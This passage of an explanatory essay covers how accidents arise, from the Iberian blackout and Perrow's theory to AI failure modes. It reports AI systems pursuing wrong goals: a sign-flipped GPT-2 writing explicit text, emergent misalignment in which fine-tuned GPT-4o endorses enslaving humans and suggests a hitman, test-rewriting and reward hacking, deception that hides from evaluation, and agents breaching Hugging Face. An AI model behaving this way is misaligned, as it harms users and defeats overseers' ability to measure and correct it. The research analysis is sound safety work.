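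In the half hour before the collapse, voltage and power on the grid oscillated in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. When voltage dipped during the swings, Spanish operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had to switch these coils manually, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32.

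Large wind and solar plants then reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under the Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to what they generated, whatever the voltage was doing. Their absorption fell with their output, and the voltage climbed. What followed took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
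| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next plant to disconnect. Automatic emergency systems disconnected customers, as designed. That makes up for a shortage of generation, which their designers had mainly prepared for, but it doesn't lower a high voltage.

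Power Magazine reports that none of the factors the panel identified would have caused the collapse alone, and that most had existed well before that day. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, but some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, which left no margin. At some plants, the protective equipment disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules permitted, or did so instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Wrong settings like these have no effect until the voltage is high, and then they may disconnect many plants at once.

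The weaknesses were already in place before the blackout, and an unusual but not extreme rise in voltage was enough to set off a chain in which each step made the next one likely. Seen this way, the blackout did not require a dozen rare events to coincide. The panel therefore recommends that grid operators check every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even when nothing else goes wrong.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

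Three Mile Island was the starting point for Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that system accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too fast for people to intervene. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex, but people there have time to fix problems, while a dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways that engineers understand. Perrow called a nuclear plant's accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

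Perrow also argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled has conflicting management needs. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, because nobody can write instructions for failures they haven't foreseen, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, because there is no time to think. A plant with both needs can't fully meet either. More safety equipment may not help, since it adds parts that can interact in new ways. At Three Mile Island, for example, an indicator light meant to inform the operators misled them.

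In *Human Error* (1990) and later papers, the psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Some holes come from mistakes people make on the day, and others from decisions made long before, such as a poor design or a skipped test. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. If each of four defences fails one time in ten, and they fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But a budget cut that reduces training, maintenance and inspection enlarges the holes in several slices at once. If the cut makes each defence fail three times in ten, all four fail together 81 times as often.

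The Swiss cheese model is more practical than Perrow's theory because managers can look for holes and close them. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has objected that it doesn't explain what the holes consist of, why they change or how they come to line up. Investigators can easily draw the slices after an accident, but drawing them beforehand would be much more useful.

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in a 2001 paper that accidents in extremely safe systems come from combinations of events that seem harmless separately and may not even count as incidents. In these systems, such as airlines and railways, disasters are as rare as one in a million trips or similar units of use. Reports of minor incidents are therefore of little use for predicting the next disaster, and a new rule against the last combination does little to prevent it, since that combination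 is unlikely to recur. Suppressing every small error can even reduce safety, because operators get less practice in noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, answered the pessimists by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's flight deck, the crew follows a strict hierarchy in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing every minute, authority passes to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers also found extensive training, several people checking the same thing, and a habit of reporting small mistakes without fear of punishment.

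These studies show that good organisation can make a dangerous activity much safer than we would expect from its technology alone. They are weaker evidence about the rarest accidents. The researchers selected organisations with good records, and a good record over a few decades provides little evidence about an event expected once in 10,000 years. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had an excellent public record. He found many near misses in the archives, including some that the safety arrangements had helped to cause, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

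Perrow's theory is hard to test because its supporters can say that any complex system without an accident just hasn't had one yet. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has argued that even Three Mile Island doesn't fit the theory, because ordinary management failures explain the accident.

### Does hindsight make accidents look complex?

Hopkins's argument rests partly on an incident 18 months before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, operators saw a high water level and cut back the emergency cooling. No harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors wrote a memo urging clearer instructions for operators. A page of such instructions might have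 prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, but they never reached the plant.

Investigators can also make almost any accident look complex. Each cause has causes of its own, so the number they find partly depends on how far back they look, and they look further back when the damage is greater. Large accidents would therefore seem to have more causes than small ones even if they did not. For example, a panel of 49 experts spends most of a year on a national blackout, while a technician who resets a tripped switch writes one line in a log.

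One way to reduce this effect is to count only the factors without which the accident would not have happened. This excludes several parts of the Three Mile Island story. The presidential commission on the accident found that the two closed valves, which feature in most retellings, had no significant effect on the outcome beyond distracting the operators. It also concluded that the accident would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The remaining factors are a routine loss of feedwater, a stuck valve and a wrong decision that the valve's failure encouraged. Although the accident ran for hours, its causes were close to those of a simple failure.

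Another way to test whether severe failures really involve more steps is to investigate small and large failures with equal effort. Yuan and colleagues did this for distributed systems and still found faulty error handling far more often in catastrophic failures than in the rest. Severe failures therefore probably do involve more steps, at least in systems with many safeguards, though the difference may be only one step.

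Finding a cheap missed fix after an accident doesn't show that anyone could have picked it out beforehand from all the other memos and minor defects that never led to anything. If an accident needs five conditions to occur together, removing any one of them prevents it, and often at least one would have been cheap to remove. We should therefore expect to find such a fix after an accident with several causes.

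The investigation of the Iberian blackout found evidence of both an unusual combination of failures and a specific, fixable problem. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report the finding as a "perfect storm of multiple factors". But according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the panel named ineffective voltage control as the key phenomenon. It also found that more inertia from heavy spinning machinery, which many commentators had called for, would not have kept the grid synchronized. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind, but adds that the technology for the recommended fixes already exists. Power Magazine reports that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in southeast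 Europe.

Expected loss depends on how often an accident happens and how much harm it does, regardless of how many steps investigators write down. Hindsight in investigations mainly weakens the case that the worst accidents must have complicated causes. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that, in well-protected systems, much of the risk comes from rare events that need at least one more failure than everyday faults do and that run a long course once they start.

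### The heavy tail

The factory's explosion resulted from a single rare sequence of events that its owners could in principle identify and guard against. Automated driving has a different problem. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) asked how much a billion miles of testing would improve a car that encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

In Koopman's first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and the car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. The engineers see every kind about ten times during the test, and with luck they fix them all. In the second case, there are 100,000 kinds, and the car meets each kind once in 100 billion miles. The engineers see only about 1% of them during the test. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from one million miles to only 1.01 million.

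The chance that a kind of surprise has not appeared after T miles is e^(−λT), the same formula that governs long-lived software bugs. It also fills in the cases between Koopman's two, if every fix works perfectly the first time:

| Kinds of surprise | Miles between appearances of each kind | Share never seen in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 0.005% | 22 billion |
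| 1,000 | 1 billion | 37% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 99% | 1.01 million |

All four cars start with the same failure rate and get the same amount of testing, but one becomes extremely safe and another hardly improves. Statisticians say that a distribution like the one in the last row has a heavy tail, which means that each rare event contributes a negligible amount, but there are so many that together they make up most of the total.

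Engineers can tell which of these cars they have from the number of repeated surprises, but not from the overall failure rate. In a billion miles, each car would meet about 1,000 surprises. About 900 of these would be repeats if there were 100 kinds, but only about five would be if there were 100,000. Engineers can estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind by taking the share of all surprises so far whose kind has appeared only once. The statistician I. J. Good published this rule in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The hard part of applying it is deciding when two surprises are of the same kind.

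Combinations are one reason to expect a heavy tail in driving. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a car that has to tell a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign from a construction worker holding a portable one. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but this arrangement of them is new. Fault combinations added little risk in the 100-part system because very few parts were broken at the same time, but a busy street nearly always contains several unusual things at once.

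The argument doesn't show that testing is useless, because it assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Better recognition of people, for example, could remove thousands of kinds at once. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Fixes can also do less than the table assumes. Waymo's robotaxis kept making mistakes around school buses after attempts to correct them through training, and Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to remove from systems that learn the whole driving task at once.

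Nobody has measured how heavy the tail of rare driving situations is, and Koopman's 2018 slides mark the heavy tail with a question mark. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) treats rare situations as a critical bottleneck. If the tail is heavy, a car also needs to detect situations it can't interpret, so that it can slow down or request help. Learning systems are often overconfident in those situations, and a car that fails to detect one will carry on driving.

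## Can a simple fault produce organised wrong behaviour?

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it ran a routine its engineers had written for a different situation. Other programs work out their own actions from a goal, so a single fault in the goal can redirect all their abilities. This is the main exception to the rule that simple faults cause simple behaviour.

### Faults in abilities and faults in goals

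A worn or broken bearing makes a pump move less water or none, but a simple fault in a program that plans a delivery van's route each morning can produce organised wrong behaviour. For ten stops, the program picks the shortest route from 3,628,800 possible orders. If a fault makes it pick an order at random, the van will usually have a long day, but it will drive the longest possible route less than once in a million days. If a programmer instead types a minus sign where a plus sign belongs, the van will drive the longest possible route every day, even though the engine, the map and the route calculation all still work.

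*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) draws the same distinction in AI, between a system that acts incompetently in an unfamiliar situation and one that competently pursues the wrong goal. These failures need different repairs. For example, a system might plan using one learned part that predicts the results of each action and another that scores those results. Better predictions should make the system less clumsy. But if the scores are wrong, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system gets better at planning for the wrong result.

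### The reversed sign at OpenAI

In an early example from a real language model, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The version they used had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). People repeatedly chose the best of four continuations. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the training then adjusted GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly.

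Training on the score alone tends to ruin the text, because some nonsense happens to score well. One sample from such a run contains the words "easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from what the original GPT-2 would have written. The training pushed up, roughly,

r − βK

where r is the reward model's score, K measures the distance from the original model's writing, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

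While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually have produced incoherent text, presumably because reversing the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards text for being unnatural. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the training in effect pushed up

−r − βK

The penalty for unnatural text was back in place, and only the preference for happy text had turned round.

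The instructions told the labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The mathematics shows why the text stayed fluent. Under the correct formula, the best possible model writes a continuation y with a probability proportional to

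ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where ρ(y) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would have written it. The bug changes the exponent to −r(y)/β and leaves ρ(y) alone. Take two continuations that the original model was equally likely to write, one with a score of 2 and the other with a score of −2, and let β be 1. The correctly trained model writes the first about 55 times as often as the second. With the bug, it writes the second about 55 times as often as the first. Gibberish is rare in both cases because ρ(y) is tiny for gibberish.

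The cause was very simple, a single bug in one program. The behaviour was competent but only weakly organised. Each continuation ended after at most 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model wrote one kind of sentence very reliably and did not carry out a plan. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller who saw something wrong halt the training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

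### A correct reward and a wrong goal

A program can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a program trained to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin.

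Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define such cases by two conditions. In the new situation, the system must still have the abilities needed to reach the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The first condition excludes a program that misses the coin because it keeps falling into pits.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure might be more dangerous than a loss of ability, since a capable system can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. In their experiment, the only harm was that the program missed a coin. These early results, from small programs in artificial worlds, show that the failure exists but not how common or harmful it is elsewhere.

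### Emergent misalignment

A more surprising case involves ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task. In February 2025, researchers reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests. They also asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and 20% of its answers were harmful. For example, it said that AI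 should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

Betley and colleagues narrowed down the cause by training models on three other datasets. The first contained secure code, the second contained examples of complying with harmful requests, and the third contained the same insecure code, but with the user asking for security holes for purposes such as teaching. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

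Later experiments produced very different rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used risky financial advice instead of code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* repeated the insecure-code training with several random starting points. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each, including insecure code.

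| Experiment | Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) | Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 41% |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) | One model, six measurements | Insecure code | 2–5% |
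| Domingues and colleagues | Average of eight models | Insecure code | 0% |

The methods differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The fourth experiment also casts doubt on the explanation based on intent. In it, models that learned from "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers 5–7% of the time, at least as often as models that learned from unexplained insecure code, although the margins of error are wide.

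The zero in the last row does not mean that the training had no effect. Domingues and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with about 400 questions for each. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards scores 0.4. After training on insecure code, the models scored zero on the original eight questions but 0.18 on discrimination.

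### How consistent is the misaligned behaviour?

Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers four times out of five. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse, non-goal-directed", and the later work mostly supports this description. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned.

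In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) told models to play particular characters and repeatedly asked them the same question. The answers varied more after harmful fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. If all these models had acquired the same hidden goal, they would probably have behaved more alike.

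Some of the apparent misalignment may also be general damage to the models. All eight models in the study by Domingues and colleagues gave fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, and the share of coherent answers fell by as much as 27 percentage points. The most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability. The two newest models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

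Fine-tuning a language model on code sabotage can also affect its advice about marriage. The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text, including malicious ones, and that the fine-tuning strengthens the malicious characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adjusting individual features inside models, some of them related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single feature made a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjustments could also return misaligned models almost to normal. According to work reviewed in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the change is so broad partly because "behave badly in general" is easier to learn than "behave badly only in code".

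Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that the fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had no safety training, although its answers were harder to score.

If the first explanation is right, emergent misalignment resembles the Cruise collision, because the fault selects something the system can already do and does not have to build bad behaviour step by step. But nearly all of this evidence consists of single answers to questions. These can be coherent and harmful, such as advice to hire a hitman, but the experiments seldom tested whether a model would follow a harmful plan through many steps. The effect may also be harder to cause by accident than the first results suggested. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably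 produce it, while model-generated question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did.

### Search with saved progress

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, as in the car-theft argument, gives badly wrong results for a system that searches.

Suppose a task has five steps and each attempt at a step succeeds once in 100 tries. A system that has to start again after every failure needs five successes in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so it needs about 10 billion attempts on average. A system that keeps each success needs about 100 tries per step, or 500 in all. For k steps that each succeed with probability p, the two averages are

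starting again each time: 1/p^k

keeping each success: k/p

A sixth step multiplies the average number of attempts by 100 for a system that must complete the whole chain in a single attempt, but adds only 100 tries for a system that keeps its successes. With five steps and 1,000 tries, the system that keeps its successes has about a 97% chance of finishing. The other has a 1 in 10 million chance of finishing in 1,000 attempts at the whole chain.

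The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the same point with a safe in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). The safe's lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so opening it by blind trial takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, the average falls to 500.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The system has to detect progress, which the click makes possible. It has to save that progress, which it can't do if the dials spin back after each wrong guess. And the saved part has to be reusable, so the right setting for one dial must not depend on the others. When the assumptions hold only partly, the number of attempts falls in between. If the five-step system can save its work only after the second and fourth steps, it needs 100² + 100² + 100, or 20,100 attempts.

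Simon says that selectivity can come from experience with similar problems as well as from trial and error. This matters for AI models because their training covers an enormous range of tasks. If experience raises the chance of success at each step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, even a system that starts again after every failure will finish the five steps once in 32 attempts on average, so a competent system may need hardly any search.

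Much software work meets all three assumptions. An error message shows whether a command worked, a file preserves the result, and the next command can use it. These conditions probably helped OpenAI's agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Accidents and attacks

The same calculation shows why security engineers can't reuse the figures from reliability engineering unchanged. Wear, weather and ordinary use produce conditions regardless of their effects. If three independent defences each fail one time in 100, all three fail together by accident one time in a million. An attacker who can test the defences one at a time and keep each success needs about 300 tries to get past all three.

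A bug's rarity is also poor protection against someone who wants to trigger it. IBM's 5,000-year bugs were rare because normal use seldom produced the conditions that triggered them, but a person who knows those conditions may be able to produce them at will.

Defenders can respond by removing the conditions that the search depends on. A four-digit bank card code has 10,000 possibilities. The cash machine checks all four digits together, so a wrong guess does not reveal which digits were right, and it blocks the card after three wrong guesses. A thief guessing at random therefore has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. If the machine beeped at each correct digit and allowed unlimited guesses, 40 guesses would always be enough to find the code.

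Even an unreliable alarm helps against a search, because a searcher usually fails many times before succeeding. Suppose each failed try in the five-step task has a 1% chance of alerting somebody who then ends the attempt for good. The searcher, who would almost certainly succeed without the alarm, now gets through each step only about half the time and completes all five about 3% of the time.

Harm caused by a program with a faulty goal falls between an accident and an attack. Nobody intends it, but the program selects its actions by their results, as an attacker does. The video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players did so without a malicious designer. How often a dangerous combination turns up in random tests is a poor guide to how often such a program will find it.

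### When a wrong goal leads nowhere

Many faults in goals still produce simple failures because the system has few ways to act on them. A thermostat with a reversed sign controls only a switch, so it heats a room that is already too hot until the heater reaches its limit. GPT-2 could only write text, whether or not the sign was reversed.

To behave coherently, a capable system often needs more than its abilities to remain intact. OpenAI's model stayed fluent only because the second sign flip restored the penalty for unnatural text. Without any penalty, even the correct reward produced nonsense. Other goal faults are mild. In the same project, labellers who compared summaries of news articles preferred sentences copied from the article, probably because these were easy to check. The model trained on their choices copied whole sentences 98% of the time. This was a poor way to summarise, but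 29 of the 30 summaries that Ziegler and colleagues checked were accurate.

Search also needs feedback on progress towards a result. If a program's faulty goal rewards it only at the end of a long task, it has to guess the whole combination of steps, unless it already knows most of them. Saved progress also helps little if a system pursues a different wrong result on each attempt. The danger therefore depends partly on the system's error-incoherence, which is the share of its error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.

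## Do AI models fail at random or by pursuing a wrong goal?

An AI model that has acquired a wrong goal should make mistakes that lead towards the same result each time, while an unreliable model's mistakes should vary without a pattern. One way to look for the difference is to give a model the same task many times and compare its errors.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A steady model always answers 2, while a scattered model answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the scattered model's errors cancel out and the steady model's do not. Statisticians capture this by splitting the error into two parts:

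average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. The steady model's average is 2, so its bias² is 4 and its variance is 0. The scattered model's average is 0, so its bias² is 0 and its variance is 4. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

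error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is 0 for the steady model and 1 for the scattered one. A model that answers 2 three times out of four and −2 otherwise has an average answer of 1, a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3. Its error-incoherence is 0.75, even though it usually gives the same wrong answer.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how very capable models are likely to fail. They treat bias as a sign that a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance as a sign that it is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

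### What the researchers measured

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which let them compare sizes up to 32 billion parameters. These counted as frontier models at the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the results describe an earlier generation.

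Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 5,700 came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Others asked about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training goals. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

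The only agents in the study worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. Each model ran 30 times on each problem, for a total of 15,000 runs per model.

For the coding tasks, the measure has a simple meaning. If an agent's code passes a particular test in a share p of its runs, the error on that test is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves

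error-incoherence = p

An agent that passes a test nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on it, and one that never passes scores 0. The score over many tests is an average pass rate that gives most weight to the tests the agent fails most often.

### Length, size and repeated attempts

The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, across the tasks and frontier models. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. The pattern was the same when they split the coding agents' runs by number of actions.

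Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The inconsistency therefore seems to be associated with attempts in which the model happens to reason for longer than usual, perhaps because it has lost track of the problem, rather than with long reasoning in general.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly. The errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

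Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial test in which they knew the right goal. They recorded 20,000 runs of an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, in this case one shaped like a long, narrow bowl. They trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate the optimiser's steps, then had each model generate its own steps from 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

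Finally, the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and did not change the bias. In the toy example, the model with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3 has a squared error of 4. Averaging 32 of its answers reduces the variance to about 0.09 and the squared error to about 1.09, nearly all of it from bias.

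Averaging many attempts is a form of redundancy. It can correct scattered errors, which behave like independent faults that spare copies can outvote, but not a consistent error, which behaves like a common-cause failure that every copy shares. An agent also can't average 32 attempts at an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's only database.

### From scattered errors to industrial accidents

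In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues call their results a piece of evidence that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They don't claim such systems would be safe. They also warn that models may still coherently pursue badly chosen goals they were trained to pursue, which makes reward hacking a relatively bigger worry.

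Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks involved a seriously wrong training objective, so their experiments were very unlikely to produce a failure like the one caused by the reversed sign at OpenAI. After that bug, GPT-2 wrote the same kind of text every time, so its error-incoherence would have been low. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a wrong objective will make up most of the error as models become more capable, because the other kinds of error shrink.

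Error-incoherence can also mislead when reported alone, because it is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 50 and a variance of 50, and its successor has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, even though the successor has far less error of both kinds.

The measure also ignores how much harm each error does. As with the factory explosion, a rare failure can account for most of the risk, so a few consistent errors could do more damage than all the scattered ones.

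Perhaps the most serious problem is that an agent's behaviour can vary between attempts without being aimless. An agent might follow the rules in nine runs out of ten and carry out a careful plan to copy confidential files in the tenth. If a run scores 1 when the agent copies the files and 0 when it doesn't, with 0 as the target, the average is 0.1, the bias² is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09. Error-incoherence is then 90%, even though every harmful run follows the same organised plan. If the plan appeared in only one run in 1,000, a sample of 30 runs would have a 3% chance of including it.

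Consistency across attempts and organisation within an attempt can occur in any combination, as these imaginary coding agents show:

| | Same in every attempt | Different between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviour | Always stops before running the tests | Crashes in one run and repeats a command in the next |
| Organised behaviour | Always rewrites the tests so that they pass | Finds a new way to cheat each time |

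Error-incoherence distinguishes between the columns, but the claim that broken machines don't steal cars is about the rows. Even a very high error-incoherence therefore supports that claim only indirectly.

There is also a reason to be careful about extending the trend to much longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Consistent errors build up too, and in a simple model they do so faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance s² and a consistent error d that always points the same way. After n steps the variance is n × s² and the bias² is n² × d², which gives

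error-incoherence = s² ÷ (s² + n × d²)

If s is 1 and d is 0.1, error-incoherence is 99% after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000. Measured error-incoherence rose instead of falling, so the tested models probably had little consistent drift, corrected it as they went, or let small random errors grow into large ones. But a consistent fault too small to notice in a short task could still determine the outcome of a very long one.

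Even if a system does become less coherent, it may not become less dangerous. The "industrial accidents" view goes back to Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 and also worked on the new experiments. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that formula, a system that becomes ten times as capable but half as coherent is five times as effective.

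### Critics and replies

The paper drew several critical responses on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs misleadingly from the everyday one. A broken model that always gives the same output is perfectly coherent by this measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is highly incoherent, which the critique argues is no reason for reassurance. It also argues that the small models in the optimiser experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so the result is not evidence of what a capable model would be inclined to do.

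Two of the researchers replied. One agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", though its abstract on the ICLR conference's website still has "incoherence". In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the other researcher apologised for a hastily written blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. This researcher thought the model with the tiny bias would indeed be better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would vary between copies and over time.

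They also disagree about models that deceive their developers. The researcher argues that a deceptive model fits the framework because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. The critic replies that such a model could look friendly as long as anyone was measuring it. The critic seems right on this point, because a model that behaves well in every test has no errors to divide into bias and variance.

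One commenter defended a weaker form of the inference. If models' abilities carried over to new situations better than their goals did, we would expect competent, consistent mistakes, like those of the video-game program that ran past its coin. Scattered mistakes are therefore some evidence that goals don't lag behind abilities in this way, though the commenter called this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. Another commenter noted that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. An ideal rock, paper, scissors player moves unpredictably, which would count as noise under a measure that allows only one right move.

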